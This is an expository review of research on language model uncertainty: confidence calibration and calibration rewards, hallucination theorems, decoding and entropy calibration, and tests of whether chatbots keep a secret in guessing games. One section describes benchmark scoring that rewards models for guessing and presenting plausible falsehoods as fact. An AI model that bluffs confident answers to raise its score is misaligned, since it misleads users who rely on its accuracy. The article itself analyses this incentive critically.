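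The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages, and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B.

This suggests presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it and then asking for a rating. Doing so reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method, without retraining. However, when most of the options are wrong and the model is overconfident, almost anything that lowers its confidence will reduce the error. The benefit could be smaller for the answers a model actually chooses, which are right much more often.

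Models trained to reason at length have a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three such models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. Across several mathematics tests, Qwen3 8B was right 59% of the time, with a calibration error of 34 points. On general reasoning and factual questions, it was right 45% of the time, with an error of 47 points.

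### Training calibration back in

One can include the stated confidence in the reward. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the stated confidence. A method called RLCR uses the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

The squared penalty is a proper score, so if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since this grows with *p*, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The *z* in the formula is essential because, with the penalty alone, an answer that is 60% likely to be right and stated with 60% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would get the maximum score of 0.

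In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) asked a model to state its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first confidence is the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, because before it starts, a model can only estimate how often it solves problems like this. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 75% for all eight. The target for the second confidence is 1 if that attempt's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

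They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other questions as well. Calibration errors are again in percentage points, and for CALIBER they refer to the later confidence:

| Reward | Maths | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | Accuracy on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 13.7 | 29.8 | 88.7 | 75.1% |
| Correct answers only | 16.2 | 41.8 | 94.2 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 2.9 | 14.4 | 43.7 | 82.6% |
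| CALIBER | 2.2 | 11.1 | 39.9 | 81.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but worse calibrated, while both calibration rewards greatly reduced the calibration error. CALIBER's result on mathematics may slightly overstate how well it works, because the researchers used the same test problems to decide which stage of training to report, though they did this for every method. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the model was right only about 5% of the time, and its stated confidence was much too high even after training with CALIBER.

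A method can also have a low calibration error even though its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One method in the comparison had an error of only 2.3 points on mathematics, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. CALIBER did so 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues think that reward training is limited by the confidence values a model states at the start. The model learns from the replies it produces, and training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never says 30% gets very little feedback on saying it. They therefore first trained the model to imitate examples covering the whole range of confidence. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if that particular answer is right,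 or 0% if it is wrong. For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%.

They tried this with five kinds of reward training on Qwen3 8B. On questions unlike those in training, the calibration error fell from 24–48 points, depending on the method, to 17–19 points. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

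An older remedy is to raise the model's temperature without retraining it, which flattens overconfident probabilities. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature that suits one set of questions often doesn't suit another. They instead train the model to favour less concentrated predictions, and report that the advantage is clearest on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

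### Exams as guessing games

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". So a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this helps explain why assistants still hallucinate, meaning that they present plausible falsehoods as fact. Developers want their models to do well on these tests, and models that guess when unsure get higher scores.

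Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. One outputs "I don't know" for the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 3 more right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite giving 27 false answers. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten well-known benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading scale "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer with errors.

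The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model by how much. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then an answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points by the paper's formula, though the paper prints 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In the example, the cautious model keeps its 70 points, while the guesser falls to 73 − 81 = −8.

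Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for wrong answers. With five options and a penalty of a quarter of a point, the threshold *t* is 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that one model can do well at every threshold by answering less often as *t* rises. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often may each score best under a different penalty, and neither has the information to tell which penalty applies. Testing the same questions at several thresholds would also show whether a model's decisions to answer are calibrated, even if it never states a percentage.

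*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the same case. The point about scoring is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in real assistants comes from scoring, because the 2025 paper relies on a survey of benchmarks and did not include an experiment that changed the scoring. Finlay and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made stated confidence worse on every set of questions they tried, but their evidence is about training rewards, and benchmarks influence training only indirectly.

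### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that predicting text well itself causes base models to make up some facts. These facts follow no rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, so someone who hasn't read them can't work them out. Scoring can't explain why base models make things up, since no one has yet rewarded them for answers.

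The theorem uses an estimate from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Any item in a collection of facts could have been the last to arrive, and it would have been new at that point only if it appears once in the collection. So the fraction of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear once, about 20% of the facts in further text of the same kind will be new.

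A calibrated model has to allow for this. Calibration here concerns whole statements: those that the model produces with a given probability must turn up about equally often, on average, in natural text. The model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell the few true ones from the vast number of false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With *n* training documents, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

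$$\text{hallucination rate}\ge \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the fraction of facts that appear once. Take a million documents, a fraction of 20% and a million false alternatives for every true fact. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time when it produces statements of this kind.

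The theorem doesn't cover every sort of error. It gives no reason to expect a model to invent titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training text, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Invented references must have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything it reads. The theorem also assumes an idealised setting in which the model receives no question, each document contains at most one fact, and the training text has no errors. *Innovation* (2026) adds that a "fact" in this framework is whatever the source of the documents contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

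*Why Language Models Hallucinate* generalises the theorem to questions, to "I don't know" as a possible reply, and to other kinds of error. It compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Use the model as a judge that accepts an item if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. This judge can go wrong in two ways:

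- If it accepts a fraction *f* of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model produces errors at least a fraction *f* of the time.
- If it rejects a fraction *m* of the valid text, a calibrated model must also give a total probability of *m* to the items below the threshold. The |*V*| valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, and the rest belongs to errors.

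The judge's own error rate is (*f* + *m*)/2, which gives

$$\text{error rate}\ge 2\times\text{judge's error rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where *δ* is the model's miscalibration at this one threshold. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore produces false statements as well. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that this is close to the best possible bound, because some calibrated models do no worse.

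In a test for the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, and told to give a date only if it knew it. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain on its own, but repeating the question revealed the uncertainty.

### Abstaining, searching and the cost in accuracy

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that a model can decline to answer, and says that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would predict ordinary text poorly, so training on log loss doesn't produce such a program.

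*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that any program forced to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently rich class must get some wrong. Abstaining avoids those errors but leaves questions unanswered, and a model that always abstains is useless. *I-CALM* (2026) divides the practical methods into those that train a model to abstain and those that add a refusal rule to a model that is already trained. Both need a way to tell which answers are doubtful, or the model will withhold good answers along with bad ones.

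Searching the web or a database supplies facts that the model never learned. Kalai and Vempala suggest that even a database built from the training text could help, because it would hold facts that appear there several times but that the model failed to retain. When a search finds nothing, though, right/wrong scoring still favours a guess. Search is also little use for mistakes such as miscounting letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, correctly answered 1.

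Kalai and Vempala describe post-training as reducing hallucination but worsening calibration. They measure calibration by comparing how often a model produces a statement with how often that statement appears in text, which is different from measuring its confidence in an answer. A model can express its uncertainty accurately without asserting anything false. If it has no information about someone's birthday, for example, it can answer "I don't know" or give a date and state that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

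Calibrated confidence also does not have to make answers less accurate. The RLCR reward is highest for the most likely answer, and CALIBER lowered the accuracy of Finlay and colleagues' larger model on mathematics by only 1.6 points. Accuracy can fall further in practice. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 60% after training for correct answers only, 58% with CALIBER and 43% with RLCR. The smaller model showed no such drop with RLCR, so the larger model's drop probably comes from how its training run went rather than from a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

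## What happens when a model writes by sampling from its own uncertainty?

A language model can give "blue" a probability of 50% and "green" 25% without choosing between them, but to write text, one word has to be chosen. A program picks one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the context, and runs the model again to get a distribution for the next token. The model processes the chosen token just as it would one from a human writer, so an odd choice affects everything that follows.

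### Ways of choosing a token

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability that the model gives it. Most other rules change the distribution and then sample from the result. Temperature, *T*, makes it sharper or flatter:

$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favour the likely tokens, and as *T* approaches zero the rule becomes greedy decoding.

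Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) dates top-k to 2018 and top-p to 2020. Min-p sampling, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the most likely token's, so it removes more tokens when the model is confident and fewer when it isn't.

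Here is what these rules do to the four words that can follow the Walden sentence, if the model starts with the true probabilities:

| Rule | blue | green | clear | still | Entropy (bits) | Log loss on real text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 72.7% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.19 | 1.96 |
| Temperature 2 | 36.9% | 26.1% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 1.94 | 1.81 |
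| Top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 0 | 1.38 | infinite |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | infinite |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. This lowers the model's entropy from 1.75 bits to 1.19, but real writers still use the four words as often as before, so the model is overconfident and its log loss rises to 1.96 bits. At a temperature of 2 the model is underconfident, and its log loss is also above 1.75 bits. Truncation makes the log loss infinite because writers sometimes use the words it has removed.

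The truncation rules differ more when one word is nearly certain. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 90% and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 10% equally. Top-k with *k* = 50 keeps 49 of the unsuitable tokens, while top-p at 0.9 and min-p at one tenth keep only the favourite. But if the program first applies a temperature of 2, the favourite falls to 3%, and top-p keeps about 9,000 of the others. Min-p still keeps only the favourite at that temperature, but at a temperature of 5 each unsuitable token has slightly more than a tenth of the favourite's probability, so min-p keeps them all.

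*Min-k Sampling* (2026) shows a similar failure in a real model. After "The capital of France is", the paper's rule kept only "Paris" at temperatures of both 1 and 5, while other rules let in unsuitable tokens. After "The next word could be", it kept eight tokens. The rule is based on a sharp drop in the model's raw scores, which doesn't depend on the temperature. Truncating before applying the temperature can also avoid the problem.

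### Why neither extreme works well

Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive, generic text, even though each token is the best single guess. Ahmed and Singh explain this in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) with a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Each sequence with 13 to 15 heads is less likely still, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is 53%. Choosing the most likely word every time is like tossing 20 heads in a row. In experiments they review, people's ratings of a text rose with its probability up to a point and then fell.

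Plain sampling has the opposite problem, because small errors add up. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability on unsuitable tokens at each step, a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that a cut-off can remove every token that cannot come next if the model's probability for each token is at least $e^{-\delta}$ times the true one. The true probabilities of the possible tokens add up to 1, so the model gives them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1-e^{-\delta}$ for any impossible token, and a cut-off at this level removes it. For *δ* = 0.05, the cut-off is 4.9%.

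The cut-off also removes every suitable word with a probability below 4.9%. The assumption is also hard to meet. In Kar's experiments, small models typically gave rare tokens about 7% of their true frequency, and allowing for errors that large would require a cut-off of 93%. The theorem explains why truncation can work, but programmers still have to find a good cut-off by trial and error.

### Entropy calibration

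On web pages that people wrote, base models' average entropy is close to their log loss. When a model writes, however, its contexts increasingly consist of its own text. A model *q* is entropy calibrated if the texts it writes are, on average, as surprising to it as the texts that people write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[-\log q(Y)]=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}[-\log q(Y)]$$

Here *Y* is a whole text and *p* is the true distribution of human texts. The left side is the model's entropy over whole texts, and the right side is its log loss.

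The surprisal of sampled text is a good guide to the model's uncertainty while writing it. Mudumbai and Bell (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, argue that the average surprisal of a long sampled text approaches the average entropy of the distributions its tokens came from. Each token's surprisal is above or below the entropy by chance, and these deviations mostly cancel. If the deviations are typically 3 bits, the average surprisal over 900 tokens is typically within 0.1 bits of the average entropy. But low surprisal doesn't prove that a model wrote a text, because a very predictable text from another source could have an even lower average.

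Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced this kind of calibration and found that four language models failed the test. The figures are perplexities:

| Model | Trained on | Human text | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
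| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's entropy started near its log loss, at 4.6 bits per token, and rose to 5.9 as the generated text got longer.

They also proved a limit on how far the two can diverge. Let *ε* be the model's KL divergence from the true distribution per token, *T* here the length of the text, and *M* the size of the vocabulary. After a tiny adjustment that keeps every probability above zero, the gap between log loss and entropy per token is at most

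$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the average of a bounded quantity differs between two distributions by at most the quantity's largest value times the square root of twice their KL divergence. The divergence over a whole text is *ε* times the text's length, so the bound loosens as the text grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens, an *ε* of 0.0001 nats allows a gap of 4.8 nats. An *ε* of 0.001 nats gives a bound of 15 nats, which is uninformative because the entropy cannot exceed 10.8 nats.

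A hypothetical model shows how such a small error can do so much damage. At each step, it samples from the true distribution with a probability of 99.9%. Otherwise it writes a nonsense token, and from then on it chooses tokens completely at random. Human text never contains the nonsense token, so the model's log loss on human text is only 0.001 nats per token above the minimum. But 63% of the texts it generates have turned into gibberish by the thousandth token.

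### Do larger models drift less?

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang tested whether the problem shrinks as models grow. They used 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story from Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, along with the writing prompt or the problem where there was one, and had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They averaged the entropy at each step over 5,000 continuations of each kind of text and compared it with the log loss at the same position in the human text.

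As the text went on, the log loss stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy rose well above it. Large models drifted about as fast as small ones on Wikipedia and stories, but larger models drifted more slowly on code.

Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. In a simplified version of the problem, a model learns from *m* tokens whose frequencies follow a power law, so that the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. It then writes by drawing from the tokens it has seen. If it happens to write one that it saw only once, it has too little experience of what comes next, and its entropy jumps by a fixed amount *C*. With a small probability *r* of this at each step, the average entropy after *t* steps is about

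$$H_t\approx H_0+r\,t\,C$$

If *r* is 0.0001 and *C* is 5 bits, the entropy rises by half a bit over 1,000 steps. Here *r* is the share of training tokens that appear exactly once, the same quantity that Kalai and Vempala used for facts. In a large sample, this share is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. When *α* is close to 1, as it is for words in prose, the share barely falls as the training text grows, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. Code has fewer rare tokens and an *α* of about 1.5, so the share falls faster.

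The researchers compared these predictions with how the gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size. An exponent of zero means no improvement, and a more negative one means faster improvement:

| Text | *α* | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
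| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Overall, the exponent was around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Halving the gap therefore requires about ten times as many parameters for code and about a million times as many for prose, so making models larger will not solve the problem for prose.

That conclusion about size is better supported than the explanation. Three kinds of text are too few to establish a link between *α* and the exponent, and the match doesn't show that rare tokens set off the drift. The formula also assumes an infinite vocabulary. Power-law frequencies can then add up to 1 only if *α* is above 1, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to the Wikipedia text. The newer models' better exponents might come from a late stage of training on cleaner and less varied text, but most of the developers haven't published the details.

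In excerpts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, text at around 2.5 nats per token was mostly fluent encyclopaedia prose, and text above about 5 nats was gibberish. Below 1 nat, the model produced a long alphabetical list of tropical storms and an apparent copy of the Wikipedia article on an episode of *The Office*.

### Lower entropy at the cost of higher loss

Lowering a calibrated model's sampling temperature makes it overconfident about the next token, but it also counteracts the drift over a long text. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that lower temperatures reduced the entropy and raised the log loss on human text. Entropy and log loss were equal at a similar temperature for small and large models, which may explain why people use similar settings for both.

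Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had a similar effect. This helps explain how assistants can write long, coherent replies even though their base models drift. In the largest Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning lowered the entropy too far, below the log loss, much as post-training often leaves a model overconfident in its answers. In Llama 3 it seemed to make calibration worse, but the researchers suspected that a fault in the tokeniser's configuration was the cause.

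### Can the entropy fall without raising the loss?

In theory, it can. Braverman and colleagues proposed sharpening the distribution over whole texts instead of sharpening one token at a time:

$$q_a(Y)=\frac{q(Y)^{1+a}}{\sum_{Y'}q(Y')^{1+a}}$$

The argument about easy corrections also applies to whole texts. Setting *a* to zero leaves the model unchanged, so choosing the *a* that minimizes log loss on human text cannot make the loss worse. At that minimum, the slope of the loss is zero. The slope equals the average surprisal of human texts minus that of the adjusted model's texts, both measured with the original model, so the two averages are equal.

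Suppose a text can open with either of two words, each with a probability of 50%. After the first word the rest of the text is certain, and after the second there are four equally likely continuations. An ordinary temperature of 0.5 leaves the opening at 50–50, but squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.5² = 0.25 for the first opening and 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625 for the second, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. The method makes openings that lead to a lot of uncertainty later less likely.

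Unfortunately, the sum in the formula runs over every possible text, which no computer can calculate. Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment to each token:

$$\tilde q(y_t)\propto q(y_t)^{1+a_t}\,e^{-a_t H_{\text{future}}(y_t)}$$

Here $H_{\text{future}}(y_t)$ is the entropy of the rest of the text if the model writes $y_t$ next. With $a_t = 1$, the formula also gives 80% and 20% in the example. The procedure works backwards from the last token, choosing each $a_t$ to minimise the log loss and training predictors to estimate the future entropy. If the predictors are accurate on new text, the adjusted model is provably close to entropy calibrated and its log loss is no higher than before.

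The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and vocabulary token. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary the size of OLMo's, that is about 100 million predictors. The proof shows only that entropy can be lowered without reducing coverage of human text.

Ahmed and Singh offer a version called EPIC that takes less computation because it estimates the entropy of only the next few tokens, and only for a few candidates at each step. It did better than top-k, top-p and min-p on mathematical problems, and another language model usually chose its stories and summaries over theirs. They say EPIC avoids both repetition and gibberish, but its formula uses a single weight for future entropy, so at any one setting it can discourage high entropy or low entropy but not both.

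### Comparing model writing with human writing

Some researchers compare model and human writing by measuring how much probability a model assigns to each. Others count patterns in the finished texts, but these counts provide little direct evidence of how uncertain the model was.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each of 28 models was given the start of a story and generated a continuation as long as the writer's next sentence, sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Sui then used the same model to compute the surprisal of both versions. The writer's sentence typically had two to four times the surprisal of the model's. Post-training usually widened the gap. For Gemma 3 4B, the ratio on the *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.21 in the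 base model to 3.90 in the assistant.

Comparing the surprisal of the author's text with that of the model's text tests entropy calibration over one sentence, since the first is a log loss and the second estimates the model's entropy. The result for base models is puzzling, because Cao and colleagues found entropy above log loss. Three explanations are possible, though no one has tested them. Sui's models always continued human text, so errors had little time to build up. Sui also reports medians, and a few texts that turn into gibberish can raise an average a lot but hardly change a median. Finally, literary fiction may be unlike most training text, which could make a model overconfident.

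Most of the gap also depends on which model measures it. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score the writing of four other assistants, the authors' sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as the models'. The difference was clearer in how much the earlier part of the story helped predict each sentence. On the *New Yorker* stories, it reduced Llama's surprise by 1.31 nats per token for the authors' sentences and by 1.73 to 1.93 nats for the models'. The assistants' sentences therefore followed more closely from what the story had already set up. These results describe the assistants' output as scored by another model, not their own uncertainty.

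Sui also reports that more surprising writing gets higher quality scores, but the correlation is only about 0.1, and the scores came from another model instead of human readers.

Studies that count patterns in texts give a mixed picture:

- In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), human and model texts had similar entropy, but a compression program could shrink the model texts more, especially the long ones. This suggests that the models repeated themselves more.
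- Tanaka-Ishii compared long texts by four GPT models with novels of similar length. In GPT-5's texts, the variety of character strings grew faster with the length of the string than in the novels, which Tanaka-Ishii interprets as less reuse of earlier material. The novels differed more from each other than the GPT texts did.
- In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used words more evenly than any model when completing sentences, but Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature beat them at word association.
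- Scharringhausen (2026), in *Entropy in Large Language Models*, estimated 0.62 bits per word for essays by 18 models at temperatures up to 1, against 0.72 for written American English and 1.26 for speech.

The last of these results is the weakest. The method counts strings of up to six characters, and there are billions of possible strings, so even 100 million words are too few. At a temperature of 1.5, it gave negative entropies, which are impossible. Its estimates also hardly changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, although a higher temperature always makes each prediction more uncertain.

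### What less variety costs

Raising the surprisal of each text will not necessarily make a collection of texts more varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) gives two examples of story endings. "Joel fired the cook when things went too far downhill" was quite predictable, at 0.78 bits per byte, but came from a set with high diversity. "He scored winner" had a higher surprisal of 1.78 bits per byte, partly because of its odd grammar, but came from a set with low diversity.

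Lower entropy usually helps someone who wants one reliable answer, because the model is less likely to produce nonsense. It is a disadvantage for someone who needs many different texts. If a model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. But if sharpening makes the model repeat the same answer, ten attempts are no better than one. Sharpening also makes the text less useful for training other models, because it removes rare cases that the new model would need to learn.

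The loss can also be spread over many writers. Sui cites earlier research in which help from a model made writers' stories more similar to each other, even when the individual stories seemed creative. Each writer may be satisfied with their own story, and only someone who reads many of them will notice the similarity.

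## Can a model keep a secret while someone guesses it?

A chatbot asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it will usually reply that it has one in mind. A person who gives that reply knows a number that isn't in the conversation, and learning it would remove up to 3.32 bits of the guesser's uncertainty. A chatbot that has written only "I've thought of a number" generally has no such knowledge, because of the way it produces text.

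### Where chance enters

The same text always gives the same next-token probabilities, so a program can pick a number at random only when it samples a token from them. The program may store intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text alone.

When the player asks "Is it 7?", the probability of "yes" therefore depends only on the conversation, including any hidden reasoning the program keeps. A secret could still exist in two ways. The calculation might arrive at the same number whenever it processes the same conversation, like a host who always picks 7. Or the wording of a reply might encode the number, for example if the chatbot opened with "Sure" for even numbers and "Okay" for odd ones. But if two conversations are identical word for word, the chatbot can't have 3 as its secret number in one and 8 in the other.

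### A reveal that changes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a game of twenty questions with a chatbot as the host. The chatbot doesn't commit to an object at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer shrinks the set of objects still possible. It settles on one only when the player gives up and asks for the answer. They use the game to illustrate the broader claim that a chatbot improvises its character from a range of possible ones instead of playing a single fixed role.

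Many chat programs let the user regenerate the last reply, which can test whether the chatbot settled on an object at the start. If it names a violin the first time and a teapot the second, and both fit every earlier answer, then no single object determined its answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue from how the models work and don't report how often the named object changes. Getting the same object each time would prove little, because the earlier answers may leave only one likely choice. Once they have established that the object is a long, curved, yellow fruit, almost any chatbot would name a banana.

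Within a single game, a host who improvises can be just as fair as one with a secret. Suppose all ten numbers are equally likely and the player asks whether the number is above 5. The improviser answers "yes" 50% of the time. After a "yes", five numbers remain, so the improviser answers "yes" to "Is it 7?" 20% of the time. The chance of both answers is 10%, the same as for a host who drew a number at the start. If the improviser always uses the right conditional probabilities, this works for any series of questions, and no player could tell the two hosts apart from one conversation. An improviser can be detected only if its probabilities are wrong, or if someone replays the game from the same point and gets different answers.

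### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested the probabilities. They began each conversation by asking the model to think of an integer from 1 to *n*, then inserted a fixed acknowledgement that it had done so. They then asked about one number, *i*, and started a new conversation for the next question.

Suppose a host picks the number *x* with probability *P*(*x*) before hearing the question, and answers honestly. The host says "yes" to *i* only if *x* = *i*, so the probability of a "yes" is *P*(*i*). Adding these up gives

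$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{yes to } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(i)=1$$

This holds even for a host with strong favourites, because a higher probability for one number means lower probabilities for others.

The researchers asked 17 models about each number from 1 to 10, with 200 trials per number, and added up each model's "yes" rates for the ten numbers. Eleven models had sums of 0.05 or less, so they almost always said "no". Llama 3.1 8B had a sum of 0.98, one version of GPT-4o had 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, 1.195. Models trained to reason also failed, with sums of about 0 for o1-mini, 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. The models said "yes" most often to 7.

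Huang and colleagues suggest that the models predict each answer separately. Any one guess from 1 to 10 is probably wrong, so "no" is the likelier answer. A host that says "no" to all ten numbers has made the best prediction each time, but its answers can't all be true.

The sum of 1.085 for GPT-4o is within ordinary sampling error of 1, which could suggest that this version does choose a number. But a host with a fixed secret would have a sum of 1 for every range, and the same version of GPT-4o did not:

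| Numbers from 1 to | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

The model answered "no" to both numbers when it had two to choose from, and "yes" to more than two on average when it had three. The good result for ten numbers was therefore a coincidence.

The test can show that a host has not chosen a number, but even a sum of exactly 1 for every range would not prove that it had. A host could ignore the conversation and say "yes" to each question with a probability of 10%. For ten numbers, the sum would be 1. If a player asked this host about all ten numbers in one conversation, the host would deny all of them 35% of the time and say "yes" to at least two 26% of the time.

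### Contradictions in longer games

A second experiment tested whether models contradict themselves within a conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and then compare it with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A model contradicted itself when no object could fit all its answers, for example if it said the object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and reached the 250-question maximum without a contradiction in 13.5% of its games.

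Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored secret, but their control experiment weakens that explanation. Even when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it completed only 27.5% of games without a contradiction. The model apparently makes enough mistakes in simple comparisons to fail most games even with a stored secret.

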